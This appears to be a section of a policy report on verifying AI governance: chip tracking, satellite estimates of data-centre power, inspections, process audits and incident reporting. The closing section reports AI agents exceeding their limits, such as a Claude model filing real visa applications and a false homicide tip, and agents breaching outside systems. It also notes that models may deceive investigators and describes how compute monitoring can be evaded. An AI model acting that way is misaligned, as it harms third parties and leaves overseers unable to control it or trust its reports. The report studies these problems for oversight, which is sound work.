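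In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are, and would let the government choose between inspections, company statements and location signals. The chip industry's association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could track its chips.

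The choice of method matters because a government that settles for statements from companies is back to trusting declarations. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, also fairly points out that a House committee's version of the bill calls the inspections "periodic" without requiring them to be unannounced, and that an owner who knows the date can move the chips.

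### Power, buildings and heat

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses: cooling units with visible fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that how much power its computers can use. At a Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Permits for diesel generators give another estimate, and drones with thermal cameras can help show whether a site is running.

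The analysts at first wrongly put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They now expect an estimate of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that when the project began, its 13 American sites held about 15%. It now covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of power for computing equipment. Satellites can observe sites where inspectors aren't welcome. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest site in the world. Much of the uncovered capacity may be in smaller buildings that nobody has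 studied yet, so it isn't necessarily secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements. The recommendation is reasonable, but the paper's author worked on Epoch AI's project, so the two sources don't independently confirm each other. Neither images nor electricity meters show who rents the chips or what they compute. A climate simulation draws steady power, as AI training does, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm.

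### Comparing a site with a declaration

Suppose the invented company from the previous calculations declares that it trained its model at a particular site, with 10,000 chips for 52 days and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Permits and the substation point to a supply of 100 MW. The overseer assumes that:

- the site's total power is 1.4 times what its computing equipment uses, Epoch AI's default for companies other than the largest cloud firms;
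- each chip draws 700 watts, like an H100, and the rest of the computing equipment raises this by a factor of 1.74;
- each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and reaches 40% of it.

The largest run possible there in 90 days follows in three steps:

100 MW ÷ 1.4 ≈ 71.4 MW for computing equipment

71.4 MW ÷ (700 W × 1.74) ≈ 58,600 chips

58,600 × (7.78 × 10^6 seconds) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

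That is ten times the declared run and above California's threshold. If the power estimate were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the ceiling could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.6 × 10^26. The ceiling would double if the developer used 8-bit arithmetic, which chips like the H100 perform about twice as fast.

The other chips may have served customers or stood idle, so none of this shows that the company lied. Electricity use narrows the possibilities. The declared run needs about 17 MW for 52 days, or an average of about 10 MW over the 90 days. Large data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity. If this one averaged 70 MW, the declared run leaves about 60 MW unexplained, and the overseer can ask the company what used it.

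The method is weakest at the biggest sites. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. If the site ran at 40% of those chips' 8-bit speed, it could perform 6.8 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. It would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 32 hours. A run of that size would use only 1.5% of the site's capacity over the 90 days, which is far too little to show up in an estimate based on fans and substations.

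### Inspectors, sensors and interviews

On-site inspections can replace many of these assumptions with chip counts. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech version in which inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. This requires physical access but no new technology.

Inspectors can't learn what chips did just by counting them. Software classifiers can distinguish AI training from other work by its power use, network traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only where the data centre cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against owners who disguise training as other work. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when the owner is a state, though easier if inspectors can see the code for a while and learn what undisguised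 work looks like. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to users but not the updates that a large training run needs to exchange.

Baker and colleagues also propose that trusted computers repeat random segments of the declared training and compare the results, while sensors record how much power the chips draw. An owner who hid a secret run among the declared work would have to explain why that work was so slow or used so much electricity. Once the overseer had verified enough chip-hours, too few would remain to carry out a violation.

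Interviews need no sensors. A large project employs many people, and their accounts may contradict each other or the records. How well interviews work depends on how many of those people know what is being hidden and how well they lie.

### Six layers and what they share

Baker and colleagues group these methods by similarity into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, could carry out all four checks by itself.

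| Layer | What it would catch | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | False accounts of what the chips computed; with built-in locks, any forbidden use | Design flaws, or a manufacturer the overseer can't trust |
| Taps on the links between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Tampering, or traffic made to look innocent |
| Power and other sensors, with repeated runs | Unexplained computation and results nobody can reproduce | Faked training records, or violations within the margin of error |
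| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know and will report | A few loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Inconsistent stories | Good liars |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Good concealment; others may also doubt the findings |

I'd be more cautious than the paper about calling the layers largely independent. Two layers that each catch 60% of violations catch 84% together if they fail for unrelated reasons, but only 60% if the same trick defeats both. Taps and sensors both need tamper-evident casings and trusted computers to analyse the data, and neither works in a building the overseer doesn't know about. To cover hidden sites, Baker and colleagues pair one with a system for tracking chips from the factory and the other with tamper-proof servers that block forbidden work. Such locks, whether in the server or in the chip itself, would work in a hidden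 building, but only after someone had found the chip factories and perhaps the older data centres, probably with the help of staff, spies or satellites. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail when a government lets very few people know about the work or frightens everyone who does.

Security built into chips has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

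### What works today

Scher and Thiergart consider inspections and cameras possible immediately, and they expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Limits on the links between chips would need only minor changes to existing technology. Remote location reports and "guarantee processors", sealed devices that monitor what a chip does, need new chips or an extra processor beside the old ones. However, one version of the guarantee processor could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. Most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, but they also argue that access can often replace technology, so a government willing to admit inspectors doesn't have to wait for better chips.

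*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from deployable now to speculative. A "near-term" rating means that a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), also from MIRI, uses a simpler scale, on which "high" means there are no technological hurdles and "low" means there is no working prototype.

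| Method | *Hardware-Level Governance* | Barnett and colleagues | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and trade records | Deployable now; chip registry near-term | High | Records in use; global registry proposed |
| Site inspections | Deployable now | High | Nvidia inspects some customers; treaty inspections proposed |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection | Not rated separately | In use by researchers |
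| Location signals | Near-term in software; research needed to resist tampering | Low | In a US bill |
| Workload classification | Deployable now with cooperation; near-term against evasion | High, among site-level controls | Tested on cooperative systems |
| Counting operations on the chip | Research needed | Low, among hardware controls | Proposed |
| Guarantee processors | Research needed | Low, among hardware controls | Proposed |

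The two papers disagree most about location signals, largely because Barnett and colleagues are rating the tamper-resistant version.

Samar Ansari, who wrote the taxonomy alone, based these ratings on a review of the literature from 2022 to 2026, not on experiments. He rated each mechanism by its most advanced documented version and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. A rating of "deployable" therefore means that people can use the method, but gives little indication of how well it works. Export controls get the top rating, and the paper quotes a 2024 judgement that the diversion of chips was small. Epoch AI published its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in the same month.

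Ansari's main finding is that treaties most need the least mature mechanisms. A mechanism for counting operations on the chip might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Some related features are already in limited use. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute used chips' confidential-computing features to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets.

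### Secret sites, scattered training and secrecy

Someone trying to avoid detection can spread chips across several small sites rather than build a large one. A building with 5,000 of the chips from the worked example needs about 8.5 MW. Seven such buildings could together perform 10^26 operations in 90 days if slow connections between them didn't reduce their output. Epoch AI says its map misses many sites below 100 MW.

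Developers would have to train one model across all seven, and they are getting better at this. By April 2026, startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little traffic for an observer to recognise. It is unclear whether the technique can keep up with frontier models, which are far larger. A government evading a treaty might accept the inefficiency of training this way, though an honest company has little reason to.

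Spreading chips across several sites hides them from satellites much better than from supply records, because those seven buildings still need 35,000 chips that somebody made and sold. This is the best argument for starting with the factories. It is also why smuggling matters so much, since the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed would fill all seven buildings with 15,000 left over. The argument weakens as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs, or if more countries learn to make the chips. Mueller, a sceptic whom Ansari cites, argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, which nobody could govern without total control over computers in general. That seems right for small models but premature for training runs that still take tens of thousands of specialised chips.

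I think secrecy is the harder objection, because it gives honest parties a reason to refuse. A device that monitors traffic between chips could also be used to steal the model, and a lock that stops forbidden training could let a rival switch off a country's data centres. Baker and colleagues propose shared, open designs that both sides can take apart, and secure computers that take in a lot of data but release little more than a pass or a fail. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a lock. None of this has been tested against a state determined to defeat it.

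Governments could begin by exchanging lists of data centre sites and chip counts, which inspectors can check without seeing any code. A data centre's location is much less sensitive than the model inside it, and even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

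## Auditing how a developer works

A process audit is an independent check of how a developer makes, secures and releases its models. Counting chips doesn't show who decided to train a model, who checked the result, or who could have stopped its release, so an overseer has to get this information from the company's documents and staff. Most large companies already go through a similar check each year, when outside accountants examine their books.

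### Why examine the company

Compute thresholds attach legal duties to models, but *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching them to companies. Its sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose another sum, count only spending on computing power, or combine the two measures of spending.

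Compute thresholds miss some capable small models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. Legislators without technical training can also understand a company's spending, which changes more slowly than its technology.

Some dangers have little to do with the properties of any one model. A developer may guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models, one a capable autonomous agent without dangerous knowledge of biology, the other much weaker but with that knowledge. Testing each model separately may reveal little to worry about, because the risk comes from using them together. A regulator would therefore look at how the company trains, tests,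 stores and deploys all its models, including those it uses only internally, and at how it vets staff and protects secrets.

If a duty applies to every new model, somebody has to decide how much a developer can change an old model before it counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme also avoids this problem, because a company could report at fixed intervals on any major new capability it had found, and separately on any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

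One argument for auditing AI developers is that they resemble banks more than drug makers. Regulators watch the bank itself because a failure inside it can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. They can approve drugs one at a time because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly take no position on what the law should then require, though they think some disclosure is justified. Beyond that, a law could require written risk procedures, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest rules would be like those for nuclear power stations, which include operating licences and continuous inspections.

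A company could try to stay below the spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. But banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and so few companies work at the frontier that this would be obvious. The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may become cheap enough for small firms to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer. A spending trigger goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, but it would not cover a small developer with a dangerous model.

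### The steps of an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such audits. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit institute that campaigns for independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

The auditor and the company first agree which risks, systems and departments the audit will cover, and the final report lists what they left out and why. A narrow scope can produce a true but misleading result. The auditor might examine the best-known product and find it well controlled, while staff use an internal model with much wider permissions. Or the auditor might test one configuration, and the company might then relax a filter or give the model a new tool.

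The auditor then needs a standard, a written rule to compare the company's conduct with. It can come from a law, an industry code or the company's own safety policy. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI, so auditors often have to use the company's own policy.

Auditors then seek access to useful documents, such as risk assessments, minutes, decision logs, incident files and compute accounts. They also interview staff, because written policies may not show how people actually make decisions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as auditing standards in finance already provide.

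No auditor can read everything, so the next step is to sample decisions. Suppose a developer made 200 release decisions in a year, counting updates and internal releases, and broke its own rules in ten of them. An auditor who picks 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the developer broke its rules only once, the chance falls to 10%. Random sampling is likely to reveal frequent violations but can easily miss a single serious one, so a sensible auditor examines every high-stakes decision and samples the rest. The auditor also has to check that the company's list of decisions is complete, for instance by comparing it with the logs of the system that puts models into service.

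Auditors also test controls, which are the rules and mechanisms that should prevent or detect a failure. For example, a developer may require two named managers to approve every release. The auditor first asks whether this rule would stop a bad release if everyone followed it, and then whether people do follow it. To check this, the auditor can trace a past release back to the managers' signatures. A tougher test is to submit a harmless release without the signatures and see whether the system blocks it.

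The company gets a chance to correct factual errors before the auditor finalises the findings, and the report should record any objections. Follow-up matters as much, because a finding about last month's safeguards may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, adding a review after a release or serious incident, and using automated monitoring for the fastest-changing settings. An audit's conclusions would lapse once the conditions they relied on changed.

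### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same verdict on very different evidence. To make this visible, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, its chain of thought, a few internal documents, some key staff | Tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
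| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internal data, sample logs, compute records, decision records, staff across departments | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules this time | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, continuously | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
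| AAL-4 | Continuous, assuming active deception | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | The company has kept to a compute limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Unknown ways of cheating; sabotaged hardware |

The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can find mistakes and negligence but largely assumes that the company is honest, so only the higher levels give much protection against fraud.

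Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest that a company might count as leading if, in the past year, it produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

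In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if investment began soon. The last date looks optimistic because AAL-4 depends on tamper-proof records of what chips have computed. According to reviews of hardware methods published in 2025 and 2026, the most important mechanisms for producing such records are still at the research stage.

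### Who writes the rules and who checks them

California's SB 53 lets companies write most of the rules themselves. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting the law into practice, the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they have much of the expertise, and public bodies then verify their claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which also warned that transparency is not enough, because tobacco companies had misled the public despite the available evidence. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes that passage to argue against the law.

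ARI has a point, since SB 53 does much more to make companies publish information than to check it. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), neither California nor New York requires developers to undergo an independent compliance audit. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties, but must first learn of a breach, perhaps from an employee or an incident report required by the law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

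Illinois is the first US state to require an outside audit of frontier developers. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* passed by the state Senate (Illinois General Assembly) entitles auditors to all materials they reasonably need, but does not mention interviews. Auditors must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviation, assess internal controls and recommend improvements.

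That version also has gaps. The developer decides what to redact, and even the attorney general sees only the redacted report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full text to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. The audit clause also doesn't require a developer to act on the recommendations. The maximum penalty for skipping an audit is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, so the first fine could cost less than an AAL-2 audit.

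In September 2026 California added a voluntary scheme when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will certify "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence. SB 813 does less for process audits than its name suggests, since an earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, defined the audits it covers as audits of "an AI system or model". Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, doubts the whole approach, arguing that such laws become outdated almost at once.

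Outside the United States, Vietnam requires audits and independent tests of high-risk AI systems before deployment, according to Cooley. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, and its AI Act provides for conformity assessments of certain high-risk systems. None of these is an audit of a frontier developer as a company.

No audit under the Illinois law is due before 2028, so the audits completed so far were voluntary. METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download. AVERI plans to run pilot audits, but Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it doesn't aim to become the main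 auditor.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

A dispute from February 2026 shows what an auditor could add. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The company's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rules out releasing a high-risk model without safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out the safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and had therefore broken SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released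 with the model.

People outside the company could compare the framework with that safety report, but they couldn't tell what managers knew and intended before the release. An auditor could ask for the records that would show this.

| Question | Records that would support OpenAI | Records that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the framework mean? | Older drafts, or decisions on earlier models, that use the "in conjunction with" reading | Messages in which staff first propose that reading after noticing that the safeguards were missing |
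| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | Test results and a written judgement from before the release | Earlier results in which the model worked alone on long tasks |
| Which safeguards were active at launch? | Deployment logs that match the safety report | Logs that show a later start, or exemptions for some users |
| Who approved the release? | Minutes that name the decision-makers and answer any objections | An approval with a date after the launch, or an objection that nobody answered |

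The first row probably matters most, because the same published framework could lead to either of two findings. If OpenAI had long read its framework this way, the auditor would report that the company complied but should rewrite the passage. If staff had adopted the reading to excuse a release they had already planned, the auditor would report a deviation.

OpenAI would supply nearly all of these records, so an auditor would have to consider whether anyone had altered them. Minutes are easy to rewrite, but it is harder to make false minutes agree with a document's edit history, the logs of a deployment system run by another team, and the accounts of several people interviewed separately.

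The dispute also shows why the level of detail in a framework matters. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list this among the choices California still has to make. An auditor who checks a company against its own promises will find fewer breaches if the promises are vague. The Illinois law limits this problem a little. It lists ten topics that a framework must address, though a company can address a topic without promising much, and it requires the company to justify any material change publicly within 30 days.

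### From good process to safe product

If the auditor had found that OpenAI followed its framework exactly, that would be evidence about how OpenAI makes decisions. It would support a conclusion about the model only to the extent that the framework was good.

Suppose a developer's tests catch 70% of dangerous models. Out of 100 dangerous models, a developer that always acted on its test results would release the 30 that the tests missed. A developer that ignored one warning in five would release 44: those 30, plus 14 of the 70 that the tests caught. A perfect audit of how the developer works could at best reduce the number from 44 to 30. Reducing it further would require better tests, or safeguards that work even when the tests have failed.

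Most proposed audits include some testing of models. At AAL-1, auditors mostly test the system. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and try to break its safeguards. A favourable report at either level rests partly on evidence that a deceptive model could distort. Minutes, access logs, compute accounts and interviews are harder for a model to distort, so an overseer should ask what evidence each finding depends on.

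Audits have a mixed record in other industries, which have used them for much longer. Enron collapsed in 2001 and Wirecard in 2020, although auditors had approved both companies' accounts for years. Brundage and colleagues see these cases as showing the danger of auditors earning most of their income from a few large clients. They add that even after American reforms in 2002, financial audits have tended to concentrate on procedure and miss wider problems. They also note that the public still believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, although auditors promise much less.

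Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Brundage and colleagues treat the crashes as a failure of self-certification under commercial pressure. But aviation also has a strong safety record, which they connect with advance approval of designs, mandatory incident reports and, in some cases, criminal liability. Because several measures work together, the safety record doesn't show how much audits contribute.

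Famous audit failures are a poor guide to how often audits work, because nobody writes about the frauds that audits deter. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 industrial plants over two years. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

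Under the usual arrangement, auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. The findings also apply better to some parts of an AI audit than to others. A second auditor can check whether two managers signed a release as easily as a second team can measure smoke, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a risk assessment was reasonable, because that is a matter of judgement.

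### Independence and box-ticking

Illinois has adopted only some of the measures that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The lead auditor must also sign the report, a rule that improved results in research on financial audits, according to Brundage and colleagues. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year a reason to be lenient.

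Accountants sometimes treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI would struggle to stay below those levels, because it may have only a handful of possible clients. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't make them directly dependent on the companies they audit.

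There are also few experts, and many of them hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and would limit people who recently left a developer to narrow technical tasks. Moves between policy and industry are common. *Trust but Verify* notes that two of its contributors, Dean Ball and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now work at OpenAI and Anthropic respectively.

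Auditors can also depend on a company for their tools. When METR investigated an attack involving OpenAI's agents in 2026, it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise company records too sensitive for auditors to read. That would save time and protect secrets, but if auditors used the developer's own model, the system under examination would help select the evidence.

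Box-ticking can weaken an audit even if the auditor is independent. Once a company knows which documents auditors will ask for, it can learn to produce good documents without making better decisions. Fixed checklists also go out of date quickly in an industry that changes within months. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen an investigation when they find something odd. A public body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their credentials. Giving auditors more freedom makes audits harder to compare and gives companies more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

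### Leicht's proposal to put evaluators inside the companies

Annual audits leave long gaps between checks. In *Send Them In*, an essay from September 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht proposes stationing outside evaluators permanently at AI developers. The US government would empower evaluation organisations such as METR and secure their access so that they could investigate incidents and continuously oversee safety practices. A few evaluators at each company would read its internal chat, look through logs and ask executives for meetings, and they could contact government agencies directly.

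These evaluators would report what they found but could not give companies orders. Officials would decide whether to act. If a developer seemed close to letting AI take over the work of improving AI too early, the evaluators would know whom in government to call. Leicht prefers outside organisations to civil servants because they have the expertise, already have good relations with the companies' safety teams, and would remain in place if agencies fought over who controls AI policy. He also thinks placing government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive.

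Leicht would like Congress to pass a law but doubts it will act in time. He proposes that the White House first tell the companies it wants this access and rely on their reluctance to refuse. Formal agreements, an industry body with its own standards and eventually legislation could follow. He calls the initial arrangement objectionable and probably not quite constitutional, but thinks it is better than leaving the government uninformed.

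Evaluators working inside a developer's offices would be hard to mislead with paperwork because they would see decisions being made. But daily contact with the people they oversee could also make them less independent, a problem known as capture. Leicht expects a government mandate to make evaluators less reliant on the companies' goodwill, and suggests rotating them and building up more evaluation organisations to choose from. He still regards capture as an open problem, and concludes that the government would need some experts of its own to oversee the evaluators.

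## Incident and near-miss reports

Audits mostly examine a company's routine work, whereas an incident report starts with something that went wrong. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set by its operator. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Both kinds of report give overseers direct evidence of what a system did, so they don't have to infer it from a test score.

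In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several things its Claude models had done during tests without being told to. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case, in which Anthropic had set a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found and submitted the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself told the government about them.

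### From an event to a lesson

Before anyone can learn from an event like this, somebody has to detect, classify, report and investigate it. Then the developer has to correct the cause, and other developers have to hear about it.

Another of Anthropic's cases took the longest to detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a police tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. Anthropic noticed in late September, more than nine weeks later, and told the police in early October.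 The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they also said such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

Slow detection also lets an error recur. The model filed one visa application in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Catching the first and repairing the test might have prevented the other 19.

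Incidents can be hard to classify even when all the facts are known. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. A company that wanted to report few incidents could have classified the false tip as permitted behaviour with a strange result. The most serious cases raise a similar problem, because developers' safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

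Companies that have classified an event as serious may still report it late or to the wrong place. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives two examples. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its own investigation first. California's law sensibly lets a developer file early and amend the report later.

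Investigators need a record of what the agent did. A voluntary report contains only what the company chooses to disclose. After incidents in Anthropic's tests, members of Congress asked whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, a security firm involved in the tests, had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July. Anthropic's reply did not address the question, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. The letter repeated the question and also asked whether network logs existed and who had to review them.

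The AI may also mislead the investigators. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to deceive testers and incident investigators, and that nobody has a reliable method for minimising this. An agent's own account of an incident is therefore weaker evidence than records kept by those affected, such as the police's own copy of the tip in the Philadelphia case.

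Anthropic's immediate correction was to turn off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would involve the state in corrections. Developers would notify a government agency, which would then help to amend their safety and security procedures.

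Sharing incident reports helps when other developers then check their own records. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

### Control incidents and near misses

Three American agencies published the most careful definitions so far in October 2026: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), uses the US government's new term for advanced AI, "super intelligence". It defines a control incident as an event that meets three conditions:

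- One or more AI agents took actions that nobody had instructed them to take.
- The actions were significant.
- They compromised a policy, control or security measure that the operator had imposed to limit the task or to keep humans in charge.

An event can count as a control incident even if nobody outside the company was harmed. The first condition excludes attacks. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed and the event as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Cybersecurity incidents are defined by their target, a computer system or its data, while control incidents are defined by their source, the AI system. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into someone's computers without being instructed to.

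The visa applications fit this definition well, since the model had a practice form and left it for a live one. The false police tip fits less clearly, because Anthropic had no explicit rule against submitting forms. But the agencies include "implicit" policies, and any sensible operator would object to a model inventing evidence in a murder case. Including implicit policies helps to cover behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, but it also leaves the company to decide what its unwritten rules were.

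The same guidance defines a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find an unguarded route out of its test environment but run out of time before using it. No one is harmed, but the developer learns of a gap in its controls. According to Hoefer, near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

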